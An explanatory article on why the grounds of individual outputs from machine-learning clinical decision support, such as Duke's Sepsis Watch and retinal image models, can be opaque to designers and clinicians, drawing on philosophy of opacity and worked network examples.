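# Epistemic opacity in AI clinical decision support: why the grounds for a model's output can be hidden from its designers and from clinicians

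## Clinical decision support and the claim that its outputs are opaque

A clinical decision support system is software that takes data about a patient and gives a clinician a classification, a risk estimate, a recommendation or a written answer. *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* (Braun, Hummel and colleagues, 2020) points out that the idea is decades old. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. These models often predict better than the rules they replace, but critics object that nobody, including the people who built the model, can say why it gave the answer it did for a given patient. Writers call this epistemic opacity.

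Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced the Sepsis Watch system in its emergency department in November 2018. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure, is the leading cause of death among hospital inpatients in the United States. Every hour, the system computes the probability that each adult in the department will meet the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. If the probability is above 60 percent, the patient's card on a tablet turns red, and a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team telephones the emergency doctor.

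If the doctor asks why the card is red, the nurse can report what is in the patient's chart but not how the model used it. The developers cannot explain this either. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) reproduce the one-page sheet they wrote for staff in the style of a drug label. Under its warnings, they state that the model is not interpretable and gives no rationale for a high score.

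Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. Both groups said they lacked the knowledge to judge whether the model was valid, and their trust in it depended on how accurate and useful they had found it. Elish and Watkins report in *Repairing Innovation* that the nurses did much of the work of getting doctors to listen to a risk score.

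### Rules, networks and language models

Older sepsis screening uses points scores. One, qSOFA (the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), gives a point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state, and two points count as a warning. Anyone can see why qSOFA flagged a patient by recounting the points. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes conventional decision support as matching a patient's characteristics to an existing knowledge base, whereas an AI-based system applies a model trained on data from earlier patients. According to *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), the field began with rules and now mostly uses machine learning, in particular deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

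Sepsis Watch uses both written rules and a neural network. Black cards mark patients who already meet the hospital's written definition of sepsis: at least two signs of general inflammation, an order for a blood culture, and at least one sign of organ failure. A script checks these conditions every five minutes, and a nurse can trace a black card to particular entries in the chart. Red cards come from the neural network, and no one can trace them to particular entries in this way.

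Clinicians who receive the calls can easily miss the difference. One doctor told Sandhu that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every blood culture order, and concluded that cultures "weigh very heavily in the algorithm". The network may weigh cultures heavily, but a culture order is also one of the conditions for a black card, so the written rule could have produced the same pattern even if the network gave cultures no weight.

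Large language models, which are networks trained on text to produce text, are the newest kind of clinical decision support. *COMPOSER-LLM* uses one to look for signs of sepsis in doctors' notes, which a points score cannot read. Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR, which Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* described in early 2026, lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record in ordinary language. Unlike a risk score, such a system can give reasons for its answer in fluent prose, but these may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

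### How a neural network reaches a score

A neural network performs a long chain of simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives as inputs. The Duke network described in *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* (Bedoya, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) used 86 variables, including the patient's age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs received. A comparable system at the University of California San Diego, covered in Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), tracks more than 150.

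The network has layers of units. Each unit in the first layer takes the inputs, multiplies each by a number called a weight (or parameter), adds up the products, and passes the sum on after a small adjustment. Units in each later layer do the same with the results they receive, and the last unit produces the risk score, a number between 0 and 1. Weights can be positive or negative, so a rise in heart rate may raise one unit's sum and lower another's. The Duke network is also recurrent, which means it processes the hospital stay hour by hour and carries a running summary forward, so the score at noon depends on the patient's blood pressure at nine as well as at noon.

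The weights start as arbitrary numbers, and training sets their final values without anyone choosing them. The training program runs a past admission through the network, compares the score with what happened to that patient, and shifts each weight slightly to bring the score closer to that outcome. It repeats this for thousands of admissions. Bedoya and colleagues had 42,979 admissions from 2014 and 2015, including 8,160 in which the patient developed sepsis. They trained the model on 80 percent, used 10 percent to choose its settings, and kept the last 10 percent to test the finished model.

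After training, the weights stay fixed until someone retrains the model. Inference is the use of the trained network on a new patient. The network takes in the patient's data, performs the multiplications and additions, and produces a score. A large language model works on the same principle at a much larger scale. Its inputs are pieces of text, its basic training task is to predict the next piece, and it composes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly.

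### What AUC measures

Medical papers usually report a risk model's accuracy as its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A score triggers an alarm only if it reaches a threshold that someone has set. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of true cases that the model catches against the share of other patients that it wrongly flags, for every possible threshold.

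The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who went on to develop sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

Bedoya and colleagues compared their network with three simpler statistical models and three points-based scores on the same admissions, ranking twelve-hour stretches of a stay rather than whole patients. They also counted how many of the average of 17.9 sepsis cases a day each method would catch early if it could raise three alarms an hour.

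| Method | AUC | Cases caught early per day, of 17.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Duke's neural network | 0.88 | 10.5 |
| Cox regression | 0.849 | 9.48 |
| Random forest | 0.836 | 10.1 |
| Penalized logistic regression | 0.822 | 8.0 |
| SIRS (points score) | 0.756 | 5.76 |
| NEWS (points score) | 0.619 | 3.03 |
| qSOFA (points score) | 0.481 | 2.21 |

On these data, qSOFA, the most transparent method, did slightly worse than chance. The results probably overstate how well SIRS performs, because the signs of inflammation it counts are also part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. The network outperformed the points scores by a wide margin, but its lead over the other statistical models was much smaller, and the random forest came within half a case a day of it.

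A model's AUC also depends on which patients it is tested on. The Duke sheet gives an AUC of 0.943 for emergency visits in 2018, well above the earlier 0.88, and Bedoya and colleagues suspect that the mix of patients explains the rise. The later test included patients who were never admitted to the hospital, so only 6.4 percent had sepsis, compared with 19 percent in the earlier test. Many of the additional patients were at low risk and therefore easy to rank.

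A model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. At the 60 percent threshold, Sepsis Watch had a positive predictive value of 20 percent, meaning that one in five of its alarms was correct. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, found the same problem in a much more widely used product, the second version of the sepsis model from the health-records company Epic. Across 227,091 hospital stays, the model had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 but a low positive predictive value and a heavy load of alerts. A model can also rank patients well but give wrong percentages for their risk. This is called poor calibration, and the 2026 review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes it as clinically misleading.

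None of these measures shows whether anyone can explain why a score is high. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports a later test of Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in another health system, and the 2026 review describes its performance across health systems as strong. These results are good evidence that the scores are useful, but they don't explain the reasons for any individual score.

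### The claim that the grounds are opaque

In a primer on the ethics of AI-driven decision support, Braun and colleagues write that it might still be possible to state the general working principles of the algorithms, even for complex models such as neural networks. But they say the grounds of any single output, such as a patient's classification or a treatment recommendation, are "bound to be opaque to designers and users", especially because the output also depends on training data and user interactions. They make several claims here, and each needs its own evidence.

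The part about working principles is the easiest to accept. The Duke team published the type of network, the variables, the definition of sepsis and the training procedure, all of which a reader can learn without reference to any patient.

The central claim is about the grounds for a single output, meaning which features of the patient's record led to the score and how the model combined them. If a man's card turns red, someone would have to say which entries raised his score past 60 percent, and in what combination. Braun and colleagues distinguish how a system arrived at an output, through which calculations, rules or parameters, from why it gave that output. They take the second question to concern a causal relationship between input and output, which a model built on correlations may not reveal. An engineer with access to every weight could describe the calculation exactly and still have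 nothing useful to tell the doctor.

Saying that the grounds for an output are "bound to be" unknown is a stronger claim than saying that they happen to be unknown, and the Duke case does not establish the stronger claim. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that clinical leaders at Duke were willing to give up interpretability for better predictions, partly because the treatment of sepsis is largely the same whatever its cause. The developers made no deliberate effort to explain individual scores, but they did publish a graph of how much each variable mattered overall.

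Amann and colleagues would call that graph first-level explainability, an account of how a system reaches its conclusions in general. They expect second-level explainability, which identifies the features that were important for an individual prediction, to be regularly available for AI-based systems. This contradicts Braun and colleagues only if the features that such methods pick out are the ones that actually determined the score.

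The claim also covers two groups, clinicians and designers. Designers have the model's weights and the training to make sense of them, while a nurse with a tablet has neither. The claim that the outputs are opaque even to designers is therefore more surprising and needs more support.

A model's weights depend on the past records used to train it and on the choices people made in preparing those records. For example, sepsis has no universally accepted definition, so the Duke team had to pick one, and the network learned to predict sepsis as they defined it.

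The inputs to Sepsis Watch include things clinicians do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or measuring blood lactate, so a high score may partly reflect their suspicion. Alerts also prompt clinicians to act on patients who never develop sepsis, and Sendak and colleagues warn that anyone who retrains the model on later records will have to allow for this.

Scholars who agree that these systems are opaque still disagree about whether to require explainability. Of 44 papers that Freyer and colleagues reviewed, 17 argued that decision support in healthcare must be explainable and 27 argued against a general requirement.

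Patients could be harmed whether clinicians follow alerts or ignore them. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19 percent lower risk of death where emergency departments had introduced sepsis alerts. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* cites a study in which in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points after a deep-learning alert was introduced. These are associations, but they are large enough that ignoring alerts could lead to more deaths.

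Following an AI system's outputs can be dangerous too. Scientific American describes the case of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada whose hospital's AI system flagged an elderly woman with very low blood pressure for sepsis. The protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, feared that the fluids would end up in her lungs, and refused the charge nurse's direct instruction to give them. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The hospital would not comment on the case.

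## What epistemic opacity means, and for whom

The term epistemic opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss had argued that simulations raise few new philosophical problems. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied that scientists now rely on processes whose details no human can follow, and gave two definitions:

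- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person X at a time t if and only if, at t, some epistemically relevant element of the process is unknown to X.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X, being the kind of creature X is, could never know all of those elements.

Both definitions are relative to a person, so the same red card can be opaque to a nurse and less opaque to an engineer. The weaker definition is also relative to a time, since people learn. Time matters in another way in Schliesser's (2026) *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, where a process is opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey its steps soon enough to use them. If a model predicts sepsis within four hours, an explanation that takes a day to produce comes too late to help the doctor.

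Humphreys says only that what makes an element relevant depends on the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to count. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether users of a scientific instrument must know how it works to know that it shows something real. Doctors read pulse oximeters every day without being able to explain how the device turns light into a percentage, and few people find this troubling.

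The definitions are also all-or-nothing, because one unknown relevant element is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro (2020) argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. Freyer and colleagues also treat it as a matter of degree in clinical decision support, defining explainability as the degree of access someone has to a system's workings.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

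*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes Jenna Burrell's 2016 account of three sources of opacity in machine learning: a company or state keeps the system secret, the user lacks the skill to understand it, or the system is too large and complex. A company can end its secrecy by publishing, and a user can gain the skill by studying, but the system remains complex even then.

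Secrecy contributed little to the opacity at Duke, since the team published the variables and the training procedure. Most nurses would lack the skill to follow a description of a recurrent network, but the developers, who had that skill, could not explain a red card either. With a proprietary product such as Epic's sepsis model, trade secrecy can also keep clinicians from learning what the vendor knows.

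Designers have both access and skill, so only complexity can support the claim that outputs are opaque to them. Burrell traced this source of opacity to a mismatch between training, which adjusts a great many numbers together to improve a mathematical score, and human reasoning, which uses a few meaningful concepts.

### What a skilled person can still fail to know

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets secrecy and lack of skill aside and distinguishes three things that a skilled person might know about a program:

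- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

A person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey knew what their code was supposed to calculate, yet when they ran the same model in two standard software packages, they found coding errors that their field had missed. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the stored data, a fault that nobody could find by reading the program. Similarly, if a hospital laboratory began to report a blood test in different units, the network and its code would stay the same but the scores would be wrong, and only someone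 who checked the values reaching the model would discover why.

For the black cards in Sepsis Watch, functional transparency is easy to get because the hospital wrote the rule. Machine learning involves two algorithms. One is the training procedure, which designers choose and can describe. The other is the rule implemented by the trained weights, which nobody wrote. Creel says that someone with the inputs and weights of a fairly small network could trace every unit's response and predict the output. It would still be unclear why the network classified the case correctly and how much each unit contributed. Designers therefore lack functional transparency for the learned rule, even when they can read every weight.

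Anders Søgaard draws a related distinction between training opacity and inference opacity, which *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) applies to medicine. A model has training opacity if experts who inspect it cannot say how the training data produced its parameters, and inference opacity if they cannot say why it gives a particular output for a particular input. Hatherley and colleagues attribute training opacity to the sensitivity of learning algorithms to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. They attribute inference opacity to size, because a model may have millions of parameters, far more than anyone can hold in short-term memory.

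A model can have either kind of opacity without the other. A network with two weights might be easy to read, but if nobody recorded the order of its training examples, nobody could say exactly how those examples set the weights. Conversely, a flowchart with a million branches could be too large for anyone to keep in mind, even if each branch came from a simple count of past patients. The term "update opacity" covers cases where experts cannot say why a new version of a model answers differently from the old one.

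Søgaard defines opacity relative to experts, so these definitions are close to the claim that the grounds for a model's output can be hidden from its designers. The definitions concern what experts can say in general, so a model can be inference-opaque even if a few of its outputs are easy to explain.

### How the score arose and why it predicts sepsis

Braun and colleagues distinguish how a system calculated an output from why the input and output are connected in the world. The grounds of an output lie somewhere between the two.

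Suppose a patient's sepsis score rises after a doctor orders a lactate test. A complete record of the calculation would list every multiplication. A statement of the grounds would be much shorter, perhaps that the test order and a fast heart rate together raised the score. Even this statement would not explain why lactate orders are associated with sepsis, which may have more to do with the doctor's suspicion than with the patient's blood.

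*Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* discusses a similar gap in a DeepMind model that predicts kidney injury. Older warning systems track changes in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, so they assume something about causes. DeepMind's model may use creatinine too, but it relies on patterns in a vast number of variables and is not based on a theory of how kidneys fail. Drawing on the philosopher Emily Sullivan, the paper argues that even a very simple model can be opaque if neither evidence nor theory links it to the condition it predicts.

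A hospital could therefore replace its network with a model that anyone can read and still not know why the model works. Conversely, doctors may understand why low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis without knowing whether it affected a particular score.

### Beisbart: knowing every step is not enough

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that Humphreys's definition is unclear and too narrow. It is unclear because a computation has no single natural division into elements. If each hourly update of a risk score counts as one element, there are few enough for an engineer to look up each result. If each multiplication counts, there are too many to know, but it is doubtful that any single one is relevant.

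Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by proposing that a process is opaque to a person who cannot survey every step of its justification. Beisbart takes surveying to mean checking by hand that the result is correct. The idea goes back to a debate about the four-color theorem, whose proof relied on a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Beisbart objects that the proposal merely redescribes verification, the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly. Scientists already do this by running the program on problems whose answers they know. The objection also applies to clinical models, because a doctor who wonders about a red card is not usually worried about an arithmetic error.

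Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, to show that someone can know every step of a simulation without understanding its result. Susan knows every relevant computation and has checked them all. She might know that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and know all the values at the step before, but not know which of those values was responsible or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

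Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the extent that average scientists, having just set it up and applied it, find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding includes being able to work out what would follow from slightly different conditions, and which conditions would have led to a slightly different result. One of Beisbart's examples is a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 meters between 1990 and 2100. Its users knew the equations and the starting conditions, but they could not work out for themselves how a different treatment of clouds would change the figure, or what would have to change for the model to give 0.32 meters instead.

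Scientists can try to understand a model by changing it and running it again. Beisbart objects that climate simulations need a great deal of computing time, and that practice with reruns usually teaches people only rough tendencies. Computing time is much less of a problem for a sepsis score, because an engineer can lower the heart rate in a patient's data and get a new score almost at once.

However, each rerun shows the output for only one combination of values. Even if each of the Duke network's 86 variables could take only two values, there would be 2^86 combinations, or about 8 × 10^25. An engineer could learn that a lower heart rate would have kept this patient's card from turning red and still not know whether the same would be true of a patient with a higher temperature.

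A doctor wants to know why a score is high rather than the result of every multiplication, and Beisbart's account captures this better than Humphreys's. But it measures difficulty for average scientists, so it hides the differences between an engineer, a nurse and a patient. Humphreys's definition preserves those differences, which matter in a hospital because the people who can inspect the model rarely treat the patient.

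### Alvarado: opacity that no better observer could remove

Humphreys attributes essential opacity to the nature of the person, and the lack of skill that Burrell describes is also a shortcoming of the person. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that such accounts are incomplete because the opacity of some simulations and machine learning processes does not arise from anyone's limitations and would remain even if those limitations were removed. Alvarado calls these cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

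Missing information is a better candidate than the size of a network, since a being with a large enough memory could take in all the weights at once. If the training program shuffled the patient records and kept no log of their sequence, even a more intelligent being could not recover it. The lactate order may be another case. If the hospital's records contain no trace of what doctors were thinking, no one could learn from the model alone whether the order predicts sepsis because it reflects the patient's illness or because it reflects the doctor's suspicion.

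Humphreys could accept both examples as opaque, because his weaker definition requires only that someone lacks relevant knowledge, whatever the reason. The dispute is mainly about what explains the opacity, which affects how to address it. Training, more time or a better display might help a person who cannot follow a complex process. If the information does not exist, the hospital would have to collect it, for instance by recording why doctors order each test.

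### Are neural networks essentially opaque?

Braun and colleagues' phrase "bound to be opaque" suggests essential opacity. Durán and Jongsma, quoted in *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, define opacity just as strongly, as the "inherent impossibility of humans to survey an algorithm". *Lost in digitalization*, a paper on the future of medicine, makes the weaker claim that the path to an output is exceedingly difficult and "at times practically impossible" to trace.

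How long a person would need to do just the arithmetic by hand depends on the size of the network. Someone who did one multiplication per second without a break would need less than 12 days for a network that uses a million weights once each. With a billion weights, it would take nearly 32 years. With 100 billion, as in a large language model, it would take more than 3,000 years to produce a single token (a word or part of a word).

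In earlier work, Humphreys suggested that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a human to examine each step. Creel replies that examining every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, so a process can remain opaque in practice even if it is transparent in principle.

Whether that makes the process essentially opaque depends on what belongs to a person's nature. A limited lifespan and a small short-term memory presumably do. But Humphreys grants that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a simulation's equations, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, even though human nature would not have changed. The answer may also depend on whether the knower has to be a person working alone. Beisbart mentions the view that a human and a computer together can count as one knower, but leaves open what opacity would mean for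 such a pair.

No unaided person will check all the arithmetic in a large network, and in that sense the network is essentially opaque. But the grounds for its outputs may still be knowable. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water, which would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognize turbulence or temperature. Yet physicists understand a good deal about water because they have concepts, such as temperature, that summarize what the molecules do.

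A person could know the grounds of a score without following every multiplication if there is an accurate summary of the calculation short enough to grasp. Whether trained networks allow such summaries, and whether anyone can find them, are empirical questions that can't be answered from the definitions of opacity. The number of weights alone is therefore not enough to show that a network is bound to be opaque.

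### Who can know what about one alert

Hatherley and colleagues quote Joseph Wadden's definition, which says that medicine has a black box problem whenever the patient or those involved in the patient's care cannot currently understand the reasons for a system's decision, because they cannot understand the system itself. The definition does not mention designers, so even if an engineer understood a model completely, the problem would remain on a ward where the staff did not.

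The clinician can also see things that may be missing from the model's data, like the dialysis catheter that Adam Hart noticed.

The table describes a typical case, in which a company sells a hospital a sepsis alert based on a neural network and nobody has applied a separate explanation method.

| What there is to know | Model's developer | Hospital's data team | Clinician | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
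| General working principles | Yes | As far as the company discloses them | In outline, if someone explains them | In outline, if someone explains them |
| The model's weights | Yes | Only if the company shares them | No | No |
| The values the model received for this patient | Only if the hospital shares them | Yes, if the system logs them | Partly, from the chart | Partly, by asking for the record |
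| How the training data produced the weights | The procedure, but not how particular records shaped the weights | No | No | No |
| The grounds of this alert | Not by inspecting the model | No | No, though the chart may suggest a guess | No |
| Why those grounds go with sepsis | Only if the grounds are known and medicine can explain the link | Same as for the developer | Same, with better medical knowledge to judge the link | Only if a clinician can explain it |
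| Signs and symptoms missing from the data | No | No | Yes, by examining and asking the patient | Their own symptoms, if they are well enough to notice them |

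## Why knowing how a network works does not reveal the grounds of one output

The general working principles of a neural network fit on two lines. For each layer, the computer calculates

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

where x is the list of numbers entering the layer, h is the list leaving it, and W is the table of the layer's weights. Wx gives each unit's weighted sum, b adds a constant to it, and the function ReLU changes any negative result to zero. The last unit converts its own sum, z, into a probability:

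risk = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If z is 0, the risk is 0.5. Positive values of z bring it closer to 1, and negative values bring it closer to 0.

ReLU makes the network hard to interpret. Without it, any number of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input would have one overall weight that applied to every patient. Recurrent networks such as Duke's typically use other nonlinear functions, which have the same effect.

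### A network with two inputs

An invented network with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let x1 be 1 if the patient has raised lactate and 0 otherwise, and let x2 do the same for raised heart rate. The network has two units and an output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- risk = sigmoid(3h1 + h2 − 2)

There are only four possible patients. For the one with both signs, h1 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and h2 is 1 − 1 = 0. The final sum is 3 − 2 = 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73.

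| Signs present | h1 | h2 | Final sum | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Raised lactate only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Raised heart rate only | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |

In a points score such as qSOFA, fast breathing adds one point whatever the other signs are. In this network, the effect of heart rate depends on lactate. Heart rate adds nothing to the risk if lactate is normal, but raises it from 0.27 to 0.73 if lactate is high. The sum that goes into the sigmoid also changes by 0 in the first case and by 2 in the second, so the sigmoid's curve doesn't cause the difference. The weights on heart rate reveal little about its effect either. They are 1 for h1 and −1 for h2, and averaging them would suggest that heart rate doesn't matter.

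Suppose a doctor asks how much of the 0.73 comes from the heart rate. If we start from a patient with neither sign and add lactate first, lactate accounts for 0.15 of the rise and heart rate for 0.46. If we add heart rate first, it accounts for none of the rise and lactate for all 0.61. Both answers describe the same arithmetic correctly. Shapley values average the two, but this is a convention for dividing credit, and the network contains no such division.

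The size of a weight can also mislead. Doubling every number inside h1 and replacing the 3 in front of it with 1.5 would leave all four risks unchanged.

This network has a short and accurate summary. The final sum is −2, plus 1 if lactate is raised, plus another 2 if heart rate is raised as well. A doctor could use this summary, which shows that a fast heart rate counts only when lactate is high. But the summary appears nowhere in the weights, so someone has to work out all four cases, or do some algebra, to find it.

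### Larger networks

Nobody can work out every case for the Duke network, which has 86 variables. A summary of the same kind might need a term for each of the 3,655 pairs of variables and 102,340 triples, plus terms for larger groups. The trained network may depend on only a few of these combinations, but its designers have no list of them.

Each extra layer combines the previous layer's combinations. If a network has ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, with every unit connected to all the units in the next layer, there are a million weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers. A single input can then affect the output by 1,000^10 routes, or 10^30. A higher input value raises the score along some routes and lowers it along others. ReLU sets some units to zero, which closes every route through them, and the units it sets to zero change from patient to patient.

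Image models are harder to explain because their individual inputs mean nothing to a radiologist. The Duke network takes named inputs, such as heart rate, whereas an X-ray model takes the brightness values of pixels, and a small image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them. The X-ray model has to combine these values internally to represent anything with medical meaning, such as the outline of an enlarged heart.

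The information a network uses to produce an output is rarely held in a single unit. Information about an enlarged heart may lie in a pattern of values across many units, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Researchers call this a distributed representation. Examining units one at a time may therefore reveal as little about the grounds of an output as examining an image one pixel at a time.

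A network can also represent more features than it has units, which researchers call superposition. Imagine two units that can take negative values, and three findings that rarely occur together. The network could represent the findings as three arrows in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- a pacemaker as (1, 0)
- a rib fracture as (−0.5, 0.87)
- a feeding tube as (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a pacemaker, a later layer multiplies the two units' values by 1 and 0 and adds the results. The sum is 1 for a pacemaker and −0.5 for either of the other findings, and ReLU turns the −0.5 into zero. Two units can therefore represent three findings, as long as the findings seldom occur together. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the network loses all of them. But a person who looks only at the first unit and sees −0.5 cannot tell a rib fracture from a feeding tube. Researchers disagree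 about how much large trained networks rely on superposition.

Someone who read a complete printout of one calculation would know every step but not why the result came out as it did, like Susan in Beisbart's example. Google researchers built an image network with 22 million weights to read photographs of the retina. At 500 numbers to a page, the weights alone would fill 44,000 pages. To state the grounds for the output, the reader would also have to know which patterns among the numbers correspond to something in the patient, and which of those patterns changed the result.

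### Large linear models and long lists of rules

This problem is not unique to neural networks. A weighted sum of a million inputs or a list of 50,000 rules is also too much for anyone to take in.

This is correct about whole models but less convincing about a single output. In a weighted sum, each input's contribution is its weight times its value, so a computer can sort the million contributions and print the ten largest. A lower heart rate has the same effect on the sum whatever the other inputs are. Decision trees, which are flowcharts of yes-or-no questions, can be even easier. In a balanced tree with a million endings, each patient's path includes only about 20 questions, and the answers to them are the grounds of the output.

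Some simple models fail this test. If a model's score of 5 is the sum of 100,000 contributions of 0.00005 each, no short list of reasons explains it. A linear model that works on raw pixels has readable weights, but they mean nothing to a radiologist. If a computer tries rules in order and the first to apply is rule 40,000, a full explanation has to include why the previous 39,999 did not. A random forest averages the answers of many trees. Anyone can follow a patient's path through one tree, but there is no such simple explanation for an average over several hundred.

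A model without layers can still be opaque, so a hospital that replaced its network with a huge linear model might gain very little transparency. But if a linear model is of moderate size and has meaningful inputs, anyone can find the grounds of an output by multiplying each input by its weight. That may not work for a network of moderate size, because its inputs interact.

### Sex from photographs of the retina

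The designers of a real network might still find the grounds for its output if, by luck, the network depends on something simple. The best evidence that the grounds can stay hidden comes from networks that do something no doctor can do, because nobody can then make up a plausible medical explanation for the output.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients to predict heart disease risk and individual risk factors, including the patient's sex (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in both groups of patients held back for testing. Ophthalmologists do no better than chance at identifying sex from such photographs, according to evidence cited in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic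 retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025).

To find out what the model used, the team produced heat maps of the regions that mattered most. Ophthalmologists examined 100 images without knowing which prediction each map belonged to. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. This is weak evidence about the original model, because the maps came from separate, smaller networks that the team trained for the purpose, while the AUC of 0.97 came from averaging ten large ones. Even a correct map would show only which region mattered, not whether the model used the disc's color, shape or size.

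The important region differed between later models. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a 2024 review, describes one by Korot and colleagues in which it was the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, and another by Munk and colleagues in which it was again the optic disc. The accuracy of Korot's model also fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent on photographs from elsewhere, so the model may have depended partly on peculiarities of its original data.

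Yamashita and colleagues looked for the differences directly by measuring about 40 properties of the retina by conventional means. Combining the useful ones identified sex with 77.9 percent accuracy. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues point out in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) that testing so many properties on one dataset makes false positives more likely, and that the network may not use any of these properties.

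They trained their own network, used explanation tools only to generate guesses, and then tested the guesses on photographs the network had never received. They used 100 photographs to narrow down the list of guesses and another 400 to test those that remained. Men had slightly darker tissue around the optic disc and slightly more branching in their blood vessels. The largest confirmed difference, in the number of points where vessels meet, was 0.3 standard deviations. If the measurements are normally distributed, that difference would rank a random man above a random woman about 58 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for Poplin's model. The differences may well be real, but they leave most of the network's performance unexplained.

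Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, tried to overcome the limits of heat maps. They trained a second network to redraw an image with one visual attribute stronger or weaker, and recorded how the classifier's prediction changed. A panel that included doctors and social scientists then discussed what each attribute might be. In photographs of the outer eye, the researchers found that makeup, which is not a medical sign of anemia, was associated with predictions of low hemoglobin. They also found previously unreported differences between men's and women's retinas. They present all of these findings as hypotheses and say that the method cannot establish causes.

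In March 2026, nearly nine years after Poplin's paper first appeared, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still called the features behind the prediction elusive.

### Race from medical images

The most thorough search for an unknown cue concerns race. Radiologists generally assume they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained ordinary image networks to do it. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or the records were inconsistent. For images other than chest X-rays, the networks distinguished only Black from White patients.

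| Images | Patients | AUC on the same collection | AUC on other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (three collections) | 208,991 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | Not tested |

The chest X-rays came from Boston, Stanford and Emory University in Atlanta. A network trained at one hospital worked almost as well at the others, so it probably did not rely on a local quirk such as a label in the corner of the film.

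The team then tested whether the networks were detecting something that merely goes with race. They tried to predict race from each candidate without the image:

- Body mass index gave an AUC of 0.55.
- Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 together with age.
- The diseases listed for each patient gave at most 0.61.
- Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65.

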